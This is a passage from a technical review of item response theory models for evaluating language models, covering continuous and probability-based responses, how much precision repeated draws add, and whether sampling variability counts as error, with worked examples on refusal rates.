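The standard errors nearly agree at 0.7 because of the settings chosen, but they differ elsewhere. When the expected response is 0.95, the standard error in Samejima's model is still 0.69, while ten right-or-wrong answers would give 1.45. A respondent that passes almost everything therefore appears to be measured much more precisely under Samejima's model than under the binomial one.

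### Responses at or near 0 and 1

A common fix for an exact 0 is to replace it with a small number. The choice of number can matter more than the rest of the data. Suppose the respondent gives nine responses of 0.7 and one of 0, on ten items with a = 1 and b = 0. The estimates of θ are:

| Value entered for the 0 | Samejima | Beta, φ = 9 | Normal, k = 0.1 | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
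| 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 0.000001 | −0.62 | −0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 0 | no estimate | no estimate | 0.49 | 0.53 |

In the Samejima and beta models, replacing a single exact 0 or 1 with an arbitrary value just inside the interval can shift the respondent's estimate by almost a full unit. *Zero and One Inflated Item Response Theory Models for Bounded Continuous Data* (Molenaar, Cúri and Bazán, 2022) shows with real and simulated data that forcing such responses into a model that excludes the endpoints could greatly change the parameter estimates, even when only 5% of responses were at one end. The paper's alternative assigns separate probabilities to exact 0s and exact 1s and uses a continuous model for the values in between.

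A token probability is exactly 0 or 1 only because of rounding or a missing token, but a share of repeated answers is often exactly 0 or 1. If each answer has a 0.9 probability of being correct, ten draws are all correct 35% of the time. Truong and colleagues apply their beta model to such shares. They drop questions with extremely low pass rates because these can't distinguish between models, but they give no rule for the remaining 0s and 1s, and they name beta-binomial and zero-inflated models as future work. If the number of draws T is known, the binomial or beta-binomial model is the simpler choice because it treats 0 out of 10 as an ordinary count.

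The table also shows that responses near 0 can dominate without being exactly 0. Whether they should depends on the purpose. For a benchmark score, the difference between a 1% and a 0.0001% chance of a right answer is negligible, and the fractional model treats it as negligible. If q is the chance of a harmful reply, the same difference separates a language model that gives one harmful reply in a hundred requests from one that gives one in a million. Only an item response model on the log-odds scale gives this difference much weight, but fitting it requires token probabilities or estimates that are accurate at such small values.

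### What the fitted precision contains

Both φ and k describe the total scatter of responses around the fitted curve. That scatter includes interactions, so neither parameter describes measurement noise alone.

In the earlier beta-binomial example with κ = 15, ten draws were equivalent to 6.4 independent draws, so a beta model fitted to shares of ten draws would have a φ of about 5.4. A token probability that equals the cell probability has no sampling error, but a beta model fitted to such probabilities would still have a φ of only 15.

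Repeating the measurement separates measurement noise from other sources of variance. Suppose the fitted k is 1/16, so the standard deviation is 0.125 at μ = 0.5, and repeated queries of the same cell vary with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Measurement noise then accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Almost all the rest comes from interactions or from a curve of the wrong shape, such as one that ignores guessing.

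The recorded response may also average over sources of variation that the analyst wants to separate. In *TaskEval*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) had five code-writing models attempt each programming task with 18 versions of its prompt, then combined each model's results on a task into one score. All five models solved one database task with the original prompt, yet its estimated difficulty was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new prompts left out an example that nearly gave the answer away. A precision parameter fitted to such scores would combine random variation in the generated code, differences between prompt versions and interactions with the task.

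A model with a single φ or k for a whole table also treats shares from 10 draws and shares from 1,000 draws as equally precise. The fractional criterion has the same weakness if all responses are weighted equally, though its standard errors reflect the larger residuals.

### A test on text-quality scores

Balkır and colleagues developed their model for scores of generated text, and their experiments did not use token probabilities. They evaluated 21 language models at four temperature settings on summarization, translation, open-ended questions and detection of personal information. The scores included word overlap with a reference text, similarity measures computed by other neural networks, and ratings by a language model. Four of the five authors work for Trismik, an evaluation company, or did this work there.

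They aimed to rank new models with few items by choosing the most informative item at each step. Using an average of 2% of the items, they ranked four held-out models with an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 against the ranking from all the items, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The same number of random items gave 0.62, and a fixed set chosen in advance gave 0.71. The 2% excludes the work of estimating the item difficulties, which is offset by the savings from about 70 later evaluations.

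In six of the nine combinations of dataset and score, the variance formula predicted the observed variances worse than a constant would have. The method still often ranked models well, so the experiment supports using it to rank models, but gives little support for treating its standard errors as exact.

The fitted discriminations ranged from 1.39 to 4.67, and since k = 1/a², one score was worth between about 2 and 22 right-or-wrong answers. These numbers depend on which scores are set to 0 and 1. Suppose word-overlap scores lie between 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.02. One score is then worth 600 answers. Rescaling the scores so that 0.3 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1 reduces that to 25 for the same texts. Balkır and colleagues rescaled some of their scores this way, item by item. Converting a score to a number of answers is more useful for probabilities and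 shares of right answers, because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings there.

### Rounding and thresholds

An analyst can avoid continuous models by turning each response into a 1 or a 0, for example by recording whether the correct option has the highest probability. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the correct option then both become 1.

Converting responses to 0 or 1 loses more information about θ the farther the expected response is from the threshold. If responses follow Samejima's model and the threshold is 0.5, the binary data keep 64% of the information when μ = 0.5, 13% when the expected log-odds are 2σ from zero, and about 1.5% when they are 3σ from zero. With σ = 0.5, log-odds of 2σ and 3σ correspond to μ of only 0.73 and 0.82. When the expected response is far above the threshold, nearly every response becomes a 1, so the binary data no longer show how far above the threshold the responses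 were.

Rounding is usually milder. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 adds about 0.0008 to the variance of a response. Near μ = 0.5, that is a 3% increase for a response as informative as ten answers, but a response as informative as 2,500 answers would become only as informative as roughly 270. Rounding also turns 0.97 into exactly 1, which the Samejima and beta models cannot use.

Using a threshold to convert probabilities to 0 or 1 discards information, but it can still be sensible when the exact values are not comparable between respondents. If two language models assign the higher probability to the same option on every item, but one has log-odds twice as large, a threshold scores them equally. This is appropriate for finding which option each model makes more probable, but not for measuring how often each answer is sampled. Limiting probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 is a compromise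 that stops a few extreme token probabilities from dominating a log-odds model, but the analyst should check whether other limits change the results.

A threshold can also bring two data sources closer. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 language models on two leaderboards, one with option probabilities and the other with right-or-wrong answers at temperature zero. The average probability of the right option was systematically lower than the accuracy on the other leaderboard. When they scored the most probable option as the answer, the totals were much closer, although differences remained for individual models and subjects. The thresholded data describe the models at temperature zero, so an analyst who combines the two sources this way no longer measures how often each model would answer correctly when sampled.

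## How much precision repeated answers and probabilities add

If one probability response is as informative as ten right-or-wrong answers, an analyst should be able to estimate item difficulties from fewer language models, and a model's trait from fewer items. Three studies from 2026 tested this, with different results. In the first, two respondents with probability data were enough to estimate item difficulties well. In the second, probabilities also helped, but adding right-or-wrong data to them could make the estimates worse. In the third, right-or-wrong data predicted new responses better than probabilities did.

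### A simulation with two respondents

Truong and colleagues simulated a test of 100 questions. They drew the difficulties and the traits from standard normal distributions and used the Rasch model or the 2PL to calculate the probability that each respondent would answer each question correctly. They then made one table of 1s and 0s drawn with these probabilities, and another of the probabilities themselves plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They fitted the ordinary IRT model to the first table and their beta model to the second, using between 2 and 128 respondents, and ran each comparison ten times.

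With Rasch data and only two respondents, the beta model's difficulty estimates had a root-mean-square error below 0.05 and a correlation above 0.999 with the true values. Truong and colleagues report that right-or-wrong data needed at least 64 respondents for comparable accuracy. They must be using "comparable" loosely, because with 64 single answers per item, the information formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 for a difficulty, and an error of 0.05 would take more than 2,000 respondents.

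The result follows almost entirely from the size of the noise, which makes each response as informative as 2,500 answers at p = 0.5. Two respondents therefore provide as much information about an item as 5,000 respondents who answer once.

The simulation also has no interactions, so only noise moves cells off the curve. Suppose instead that interactions move them off it by a typical 0.5 in log-odds (v = 0.25, as in the earlier examples). Averaging over the two respondents then leaves a typical error of 0.35 on each item, which the analyst cannot distinguish from the item's difficulty. About 34 respondents who each answer once would give the same precision. Probabilities would therefore still cut the number of respondents 17-fold, compared with 2,500-fold without interactions.

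With only two respondents, an analyst can still check the Rasch model. Their log-odds should differ by the same amount on every item, so unequal differences are a sign of interactions. The 2PL allows no such check, because the conventions for the zero and the unit of the scale fix both traits, and each item's a and b can then match any pair of log-odds exactly, provided the analyst allows negative discriminations. Interactions therefore distort the estimated discriminations. If the two traits are one unit apart and the interactions are typically 0.5, the error in a discrimination is about 0.7.

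Even without interactions, the 2PL results were much weaker. The beta model's error stayed below 0.7 at every number of respondents, and with 128 respondents, right-or-wrong data did nearly as well. In that simulation, giving every item the average discrimination would have produced an error of about 0.6 in the discriminations, and giving every item the average difficulty would have produced an error of 1 in the difficulties.

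### Checkpoints and finished models

Truong and colleagues also used real data. Their larger experiment concerned how to choose the training data for a language model of 1 billion parameters by first training smaller ones. They had the responses of all 6,612 checkpoints to 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The checkpoints came from models of 14 sizes, trained on 25 mixtures of data.

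They estimated the item parameters from five of the mixtures. For the other 20, they estimated each checkpoint's trait from 50 questions per benchmark. The trait rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so they could extrapolate it to the full size and predict the accuracy there. They then counted how many of the 190 pairs of mixtures the forecast ranked correctly. They compared this with the traditional method, which fits a curve to a benchmark's average score. They tested each method with accuracy and with probabilities.

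On ARC Easy, ARC Challenge (two sets of school science questions) and MMLU, the IRT and traditional forecasts from probabilities did about equally well, and both did better than the rest, so the gain came from the probabilities. On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, the IRT model with probabilities was the most reliable method. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, its results showed no trend that could be used for prediction.

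Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to benchmarks whose items are too alike. The standard deviation of the difficulties is only 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, and that of the discriminations is 0.14, compared with 0.61. But under the 2PL, a hundred items with the same difficulty and a high discrimination would still measure respondents near that difficulty very well. The low information that the paper reports for BoolQ and HellaSwag must therefore come mainly from low discriminations or from difficulties far from the respondents' traits. In either case, a more exact response adds little because the expected response hardly changes with the trait.

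The paper says that using 50 questions per benchmark is a 99.9% reduction, which is correct for 50 questions out of 37,682. But 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks make 500, a 98.7% reduction. That is still a large reduction, though it doesn't count the work of estimating the item parameters.

None of this tests whether two respondents are enough. The five mixtures used for calibration contain roughly 1,300 checkpoints, if checkpoints are spread evenly. These are not all independent respondents, because many are successive stages of the same training run.

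The smaller experiment covered 12 language models and 120 questions from two competition mathematics sets (AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), MMLU Pro and Global MMLU Lite, with up to 2,500 answers per question. In each of 100 random splits, Truong and colleagues estimated question difficulties from eight models, then used 50 draws per question from the other four to predict pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts. Their Rasch model with a beta likelihood predicted pass@k better than the raw shares of right answers did for nearly every combination of model and benchmark.

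Zero counts are a likely reason. If a language model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, there is a 36% chance that all 50 draws fail, and the raw share then predicts that every further attempt will fail too. The IRT model replaces the zero with a prediction based on the language model's results on other problems and other models' results on this one. An IRT model for counts would benefit just as much from sharing this information. The experiment also includes no fit to single right-or-wrong answers, so it cannot show what the averaged draws added.

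Eleven of the 12 models are Qwen models or models that DeepSeek distilled, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Related models may have smaller interactions than unrelated ones. Even so, their traits estimated from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 correlated at only 0.80, while those estimated from ARC Easy and ARC Challenge correlated at 0.99 among the checkpoints. The checkpoints range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and correlations are naturally high in a group that varies so widely in ability. Truong and colleagues call the evidence from the 12 models preliminary.

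### When more respondents make the estimates worse

In their main simulation, Takayama and Shimizu assumed noisier probabilities, each worth about 20 right-or-wrong answers when the expected response was near 0.5. They simulated 100 respondents answering 100 items under the 2PL. A binary respondent gave five right-or-wrong answers to each item, and a probability respondent gave five probabilities. The researchers generated 100 data sets for each design.

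Estimates were most precise with probabilities alone and least precise with right-or-wrong answers alone. Precision was in between when half of the respondents gave probabilities and the other half gave right-or-wrong answers. Collecting both from every respondent gave more precise estimates than this split, but less precise ones than probabilities alone, despite doubling the number of observations.

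More data can hurt here because the fractional-response method gives every observation the same weight. If N_P probability respondents and N_B binary respondents have the same number of repeats, and one probability is worth 20 answers, the variance of an item estimate is roughly proportional to

(N_P/20 + N_B) / (N_P + N_B)²

Weighting each observation by its information would instead make the variance proportional to 1/(20·N_P + N_B). The table gives the standard errors from these formulas, relative to the standard error with 100 probability respondents.

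| Respondents | Equal weights | Weights by information |
|---|---|---|
| 100 probability | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 probability and 10 binary | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 probability and 100 binary | 2.3 | 0.98 |
| 100 probability and 1,000 binary | 1.3 | 0.82 |
| 100 binary | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 200 binary | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 binary and 50 probability | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The simulations show the same pattern as the second column. Adding 50 probability respondents to 100 binary ones gave slightly smaller standard errors than adding another 100 binary ones. Adding binary respondents to 100 probability respondents increased the errors at first, and they fell again only once the binary respondents were in a clear majority. By the formula, it would take 1,800 added binary respondents under equal weighting to regain the precision of the original 100 probability respondents.

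So an analyst who has precise probabilities for some models and single answers for others shouldn't simply pool them. Takayama and Shimizu leave better weights to future work. They also describe estimating the item parameters only from the models with probabilities, then holding those parameters fixed while estimating the traits of the models with single answers. This avoids the damage from pooling, but it doesn't use the single answers to improve the item parameters.

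Adding respondents of either kind barely changed existing respondents' trait estimates. Those estimates depend mainly on each respondent's own answers, and their standard errors fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items.

The 20-to-1 advantage depends on Takayama and Shimizu's assumption that the noise is drawn afresh for every repeat, so that it averages out. At p = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.44 in log-odds. If departures of that size stayed the same in every repeat, as interactions do, a probability respondent would be worth only about five binary respondents. Two studies of repeated queries guided their choice of noise, but such studies measure how much a reported probability fluctuates, which doesn't indicate how far the cell probability lies from the IRT curve.

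### Two leaderboards and 6,544 model entries

Takayama and Shimizu then applied the method to real responses to MMLU's 14,042 questions. The probabilities came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's archived ranking of open models. The right-or-wrong answers came from Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which also covers commercial models such as GPT-4. The leaderboard alone had 6,465 model entries, HELM alone had 57, and 22 were in both. Each source gave one response to each question from each model, and they fitted a separate scale for each of the 57 subjects.

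For the 22 shared models, they held the item parameters fixed and compared the standard errors of θ from each source. Averaged over models and subjects as a root mean square, they were:

| Data for the 22 shared models | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 0.126 |
| Right-or-wrong answers only | 0.502 |
| Both | 0.175 |
| Both, allowing for uncertainty in the item parameters | 0.239 |

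A few subjects with very large errors inflate the second figure. In the median subject, the standard error from right-or-wrong answers was 3.2 times the one from probabilities, so one probability gave about as much information as ten answers. This estimate is more realistic than the figures from the simulations, because the method calculates standard errors from the observed residuals, which include interactions. The comparison is still imperfect, because HELM took its answers at temperature zero and with a different prompt format, and the fixed item parameters came almost entirely from the probability data.

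Adding the right-or-wrong answers to the probabilities again increased the standard error, from 0.126 to 0.175, and changed the estimates. HELM's answers tended to give higher trait estimates, as expected when accuracy exceeds the average probability of the right option, but the size and sometimes the direction of the difference varied by model and subject. The standard error of 0.126 measures only how precisely θ is estimated from one source. It doesn't include the difference between the sources, and collecting more responses from either one wouldn't reduce that difference.

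In the fitted model, 3,697 of the 14,042 items had a discrimination of exactly zero, the lowest value the method allows. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items did. Such an item provides no information about θ, whether the response is a single answer or an exact probability.

### A comparison that right-or-wrong data won

*The Masked Advantage* asked whether language models know more about a culture when questioned in its own language than in English. It covered 79 models and 13 languages besides English. To compare right-or-wrong answers with option probabilities, the researchers hid a fifth of the responses at a time and predicted them from the rest. Right-or-wrong data gave better predictions under both estimation methods.

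The gap was modest, at least on some measures. The continuous model fitted by Bayesian sampling had a log-loss of 0.553 (lower is better), an AUC of 0.821 and an accuracy of 74.6%. Another of the four combinations had 0.515, 0.829 and 74.8%.

The measures themselves favoured right-or-wrong data. Accuracy and AUC require right-or-wrong outcomes, and log-loss favours such data whether the outcomes are right-or-wrong or probabilities. The paper doesn't state which it used. Suppose a language model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every item in a group, and so always ranks it first. A continuous IRT model that fits perfectly predicts 0.6, which has a log-loss of 0.51 if the outcomes are right-or-wrong and 0.67 if they are the probabilities. An IRT model fitted to right-or-wrong data predicts nearly 1 and has a log-loss near zero on right-or-wrong outcomes. A continuous model can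 therefore have a worse log-loss without measuring the respondents any less precisely.

AUC is a fairer measure because it depends only on the order of the predictions, so predicting 0.6 instead of 1 would not lower the continuous model's score as long as it ranked the cells correctly. The binary model had a higher AUC too, so the mismatch in outcomes may not fully explain its advantage. Noise in the token probabilities could also have contributed. So could the inclusion of four commercial models, for which the researchers extracted a written answer instead of reading option probabilities.

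*The Masked Advantage* had so much data that richer responses could not have added much. Each model answered 2,058 culture-neutral questions in each language. With a fifth of the responses held out, right-or-wrong answers would give a standard error of roughly 0.06 for a trait on these questions. Each question had up to about 1,100 responses, counting every model in every language. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, probabilities helped most with two respondents, where right-or-wrong data contain almost no information about an item. *The Masked Advantage* had far more responses per question, so its result doesn't contradict theirs. Right-or-wrong data were a sensible choice for its purpose, which was to compare how often models choose the right option.

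That study used the Rasch model, so it had no discriminations to estimate. Converting responses to 1s and 0s may do more harm when an analyst needs to estimate discriminations. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of how AI agents improve, simulated pass rates for items with a true discrimination of 1.0. Recording a 1 for each pass rate of at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise gave an estimated discrimination of 0.49, while a binomial likelihood on the pass rates gave 0.83. The researchers attribute the loss to hard items, where nearly every response becomes a 0 whatever the respondent's trait. The cutoff could instead make the fitted curve too steep if the pass rates were exact and there were no interactions, because it would then give a 1 exactly when θ was at least b.

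### When richer responses can replace respondents

The size of the interactions largely determines how many respondents richer data can replace. When N independent respondents with known traits each answer an item T times and p is near 0.5, the variance of the estimated difficulty is about (v + 4/T)/N, where v is the variance of the interactions. Using exact cell probabilities instead of draws removes the 4/T term. The table shows how many respondents an analyst needs for a standard error of 0.1.

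| Typical interaction (log-odds) | One answer per cell | Ten draws per cell | Exact cell probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 425 | 65 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 500 | 140 | 100 |

The first row matches the conditions of the two-respondent simulation. Real data are probably closer to the last row. When Wang and colleagues removed one of their nine models, the difficulty of the median item moved by 0.08 to 0.12. If departures from their Rasch model are roughly normal, shifts of that size imply a typical departure of about 1 in log-odds, or slightly more. This rough figure includes the effect of unequal discriminations, which a 2PL model would partly remove.

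Richer responses can fully replace additional respondents only when the analyst wants to describe the models at hand. The interactions are then part of what the analyst is describing, and repeated draws or valid token probabilities can measure every cell as precisely as the budget allows. If the difficulties have to hold for untested models, the interactions are a source of error. Ten draws or a probability per cell still require many fewer respondents than single answers, but there is a limit to this reduction.

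The table also assumes that respondents are independent, but language models often are not. On MMLU's questions about government and politics, Takayama and Shimizu found that models derived from Mistral formed a separate branch when they plotted θ against the average probability of a right answer. Models in the same family seem to depart from the curve on the same items, so a hundred models from one family are equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent respondents.

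The distribution of the traits also matters. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models in 18,000 simulated conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks. The classical methods could be too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Truong and colleagues and Takayama and Shimizu both drew their simulated traits from a normal distribution, which is an easier case than many real collections of models. If the available models fall into a weak group and a strong group, exact probabilities fix an item's curve only around those two ability levels, and the curve between them depends on the assumed logistic shape.

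With ten unrelated language models and interactions with a typical size of 1, the standard error of an item's difficulty for models in general cannot fall below about 0.32, even if every cell probability is exact. Lowering this limit requires more models, preferably from families not represented among the ten.

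## Is sampling variability measurement error or part of the trait?

If a language model refuses a request in half of all draws, more data won't change the cell probability of 0.5, but the analyst still has to decide what it means. The model may have a definite level of refusal, with each single reply falling above or below it, or its unreliability in refusing may be part of what the test should measure. Test theory supports four positions, which lead to different reports from the same counts.

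### Variability as error

Classical test theory, which is older than IRT, starts from the equation

observed score = true score + error

Brennan (2021) calls this equation deceptively simple because nobody can observe the true score or the error. If the true score is defined as the average over repeated measurements, the errors average zero. Lord and Novick call the distribution of one person's scores over such repetitions the propensity distribution.

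The true score for a single cell is the cell probability, p. If p = 0.7, a positive answer has an error of +0.3 and a negative answer has an error of −0.7. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors average zero and have a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.21.

The argument for treating this variation as error assumes that the trait stays fixed as long as the weights, prompt format and sampling settings do. Two draws in one cell can differ even though none of these has changed, so on this view the difference contains no information about the trait and the analyst should average it away.

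This argument works best when the thing being measured exists independently of the answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who watches three hours of television a day but reports two in one survey response and four in another. Poor recall can explain the difference, and the person watches three hours whatever they report. But a language model that refuses half the time has no fixed reply for sampling to distort, and the sampler is part of the system people use. The variance p(1 − p) also depends only on the true score p, so the supposed error isn't a separate influence on the answers.

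In classical test theory, error is the difference between a score and its expected value, whatever the cause, so sampling variability counts as error even if the model has no settled answer and the variation is not a defect. A single draw is a poor estimate of p, the probability of a given response. This justifies averaging over draws, but not recording the most common reply as the model's real one. If a model refuses a request in 60% of draws, the majority of 101 draws will be refusals about 98% of the time. An evaluator who records the majority reply is describing a system that samples many replies and returns the most common kind, while users of the actual model get no refusal 40% of the time.

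### The cell probability as the disposition

In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* (1966), Georg Rasch first assumes that each pairing of a subject with an item has its own probability of a correct answer, which he writes as λ/(1 + λ). He then assumes that λ is the product of one factor for the subject and one for the item, and that the answers are independent given these factors. Writing the subject's factor as e^θ and the item's as e^(−b) gives the usual form of the Rasch model.

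These assumptions include no error term. On this view, a disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. For a language model at fixed settings, the tendency to refuse a given request has an exact size, the cell probability p. Averaging draws estimates p but does not change the model's behavior. If 1,000 draws show that p is about 0.5, the model will still refuse about half the time.

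With human data, it is unclear what the probability of a correct answer in an item response model describes. *On the sampling theory foundations of item response theory models* (Holland, 1990) distinguishes two interpretations. In the "stochastic subject" interpretation, each person's own answers are random. In the random-sampling interpretation, a probability of 0.73 means that 73% of people with a given θ answer correctly, though each person might be certain to answer one way. Repeated sampling resolves this for a single model-item cell, because a model that gives both correct and incorrect answers under fixed settings has its own probability of answering correctly. But a probability on a fitted curve may still be an average over cells with different probabilities.

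If the probability is the disposition, how often answers change is also informative. Ferrando, Lorenzo and Molina (2001) derive the chance that a person changes an answer when asked the same personality item twice. If the two answers are independent given θ, this chance is 2P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a positive answer. It is 0.50 for P = 0.5, 0.39 for P = 0.73 and 0.04 for P = 0.98. A language model that often changes its answers may therefore just have a trait value close to the item difficulties. Fewer changes than the fitted P predicts are a sign of overdispersion.

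Treating every cell probability as a disposition makes it less clear what θ is for. Three hundred requests give three hundred dispositions, each tied to one exact wording. Phi-4's replies showed that a paraphrase can make a very rare harmful reply fairly common, and it seems odd to call such a local tendency a trait. One can answer this objection by using the cell probabilities to describe what the model does and θ to describe the part of its behaviour that recurs across items. An analyst who takes this view should report both, and should not use θ to predict behaviour in a cell known to depart from the curve.

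### Consistency as a second trait

Two respondents with the same θ can differ in how sharply their probabilities fall as items get harder. An analyst can express this difference by giving each respondent a slope c:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c·a(θ − b)

With θ = 1 and a = 1, the probabilities on five items are:

| Slope c | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | Average chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
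| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The expected number of positive answers is 2.5 in every row, so a Rasch model would give all three respondents the same θ. The average size of c is set by convention, because doubling every c and halving every a leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Bell (1982), in *Person Fit and Person Reliability*, credits Lumsden with interpreting a person's slope as that person's reliability in 1977. Ferrando (2016), in *An IRT Modeling Approach for Assessing Item and Person Discrimination*, notes that conventional IRT models of personality answers describe an item by its location and discrimination but a person only by a location. His model adds a discrimination for each person.

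The argument that c is a trait requires that respondents with equal θ differ in slope and that a respondent's slope be consistent across items, so that a steep curve on half of a test predicts a steep curve on the other half. If both are true, c describes the respondent just as θ does, and an analyst who reports only the average answer leaves it out.

*A Pearson-Type-VII Item Response Model for Assessing Person Fluctuation* (Ferrando, 2007) starts from Lumsden's explanation that a person's trait level fluctuates. If θ takes a new, normally distributed value for each answer, with standard deviation s, the slope of the average curve is multiplied by about 1/√(1 + a²s²/2.9). For s = 1.7, this factor is 0.71 on an item with a = 1 and 0.45 on an item with a = 2, whereas the slope model applies the same c to both. Counts on items with different discriminations could therefore show which description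 suits a language model better. In a language model with fixed weights, c can vary without any fluctuation, because the temperature setting alone can change the slope for one-token answers.

When each person answers each item only once, the data cannot distinguish a low slope from large interactions. Bell examined both descriptions using data from 350 boys in their final year of school in Western Australia, who each answered 40 reading-comprehension items once. For each boy, he calculated a slope and an index of how badly the answers fitted the Rasch model. The two correlated at −0.84, so boys with lower slopes tended to have answers that fitted the model worse.

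This follows from a formula like the one for fluctuation. If a respondent's interactions are normal on the log-odds scale with variance v, single answers to many items with a = 1 follow a curve with a slope of about c/√(1 + v/2.9). Many pairs of c and v give the same slope. For example, a respondent with c = 0.5 and no interactions has about the same slope as one with c = 1 and interactions with a very large standard deviation of 2.9. On items where θ − b = 2, both give a positive answer about 73% of the time.

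Ten draws per item would distinguish the two respondents. The first gives the same answer in all ten draws on only about 4% of these items, while the second does so on nearly half. We can estimate v from the scatter between cells, and then estimate c from how fast the cell probabilities fall with difficulty.

The word "consistency" can be misleading here, because a language model that always gives the same answer to the same item can still have a c near zero. This happens when the items that are hard for it are unrelated to the ones that are hard for other models, which makes its curve flat. With repeated draws, an analyst can avoid this confusion by reporting c alongside v and calling a respondent erratic only when both are low. The binomial and beta-binomial models fitted to language models so far use the Rasch or 2PL curve without a respondent slope, so they don't show how much language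 models differ in c.

### Error relative to a claim

Defining the true score as an average over replications does not specify what may change between replications. An evaluator can send the same prompt again, reword the request or return on another day, and each choice leads to a different expected score. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to deal with this problem. It estimates separately how much variance comes from wordings, occasions, items and judges. Variance from one of these sources counts as error only if the evaluator wants the conclusion to hold across that source.

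Suppose a model's refusal rate for one request averages 0.5, but varies with a standard deviation of 0.20 between wordings and 0.05 between days. An evaluator takes 100 draws of one wording on one day. The standard error of the refusal rate depends on the claim:

| Claim about the refusal rate | Sources of error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| For this wording, on this day | Draws | 0.05 |
| For this wording, on any day | Draws and days | 0.07 |
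| For any wording, on any day | Draws, days and wordings | 0.21 |

Taking 1,000 draws instead of 100 would barely change the last figure, but spreading the 100 draws over ten wordings, with each wording used on a different day, would reduce it to 0.08.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, applied this kind of analysis to 16 language models that rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They defined error as the squared difference between a model's standardised rating and a standardised measure of how much the teacher's pupils learned. The choice of model and prompting strategy accounted for only 15% of the variation in this error, and much of the rest was common to all the models. Averaging over more models or prompts would therefore leave most of the disagreement with pupils' learning in place. The analysis cannot isolate the variance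 between draws, because its residual combines random noise with the interaction of model, prompt, transcript and rating task.

Chew and colleagues apply similar reasoning to people who label data for machine learning. They divide labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator and passing influences such as fatigue. Some questions, such as whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth, have one true answer for everyone, so an annotator's stable tendency to get them wrong is error. For hate speech, they allow the true label to differ between annotators, so stable disagreement may reflect real differences of judgement. In both cases, an annotator who wavers between two sessions because of tiredness makes an error. They also offer a way to assess whether a single truth or a separate truth for each annotator suits a dataset better.

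Under this approach, evaluators can choose what counts as error. An evaluator with an imprecise result could narrow the claim from any wording to the one tested and report a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.21. Evaluators can prevent this by stating the claim before collecting the data, then using the data to estimate the size of each source of variation. Deciding which wordings belong in the population is harder, because nobody has a list of all the ways people might phrase a request. Using a single wording doesn't solve that problem, since the claim then covers only that wording.

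### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A complies with each of 100 harmful requests 5% of the time. Model B always complies with five of them and never with the other 95. Both comply 5% of the time on average.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies when each request is asked once | 5 on average, standard deviation 2.2 | Exactly 5 |
| Requests with a harmful reply in both of two runs | 0.25 on average | 5 |
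| Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10 draws | 40% | 5% |
| Requests with at least one harmful reply in 100 draws | 99% | 5% |

With one answer per request, the two models look alike. Two answers per request are usually enough to distinguish them, because A rarely gives two harmful answers to the same request.

The first position is enough for ranking models by their average refusal rate on these requests. The variation between A's runs is error, averaging reduces it, and the two models tie. If the ranking should also hold for new requests of the same kind, the choice of requests is another source of error. With one draw per request, both averages have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Ten draws per request reduce A's to 0.7 points but leave B's at 2.2, because B's average depends entirely on how many of the requests in the sample it complies with.

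Assessing deployment risk requires the cell probabilities, as in the second position. A user who keeps repeating any one request to A will get a harmful reply after 20 attempts on average, but repetition will never produce one from B on 95 of the requests. However, if somebody publishes the five requests that B fails on, everyone who copies them will succeed every time, whereas a published request works on A only 5% of the time. B may also be easier to fix, because its developer has five specific failures to work on. Which model is more dangerous therefore depends on whether attackers retry, share what works, or both.

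To explain the two patterns, an analyst needs the third position's distinction between slope and interaction. If other models also refuse B's five requests least often, a steep slope describes B well. If they don't, B has interactions with those requests, and the analyst should look for something they have in common, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. Paraphrasing the requests would help to distinguish topic from wording, because if B refuses the paraphrases, the wording was responsible.

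The slope model is awkward for A because, if the requests differ in difficulty, a constant refusal rate of 95% requires a slope near zero and an extremely large θ. Bell had the same problem with his schoolboys and dropped 31 of the 350 from the analysis, mostly because slopes near zero had produced extreme estimates of location. For a respondent like A, reporting that it complies 5% of the time on each request is more useful than reporting any pair of c and θ.

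### Response bias that repetition preserves

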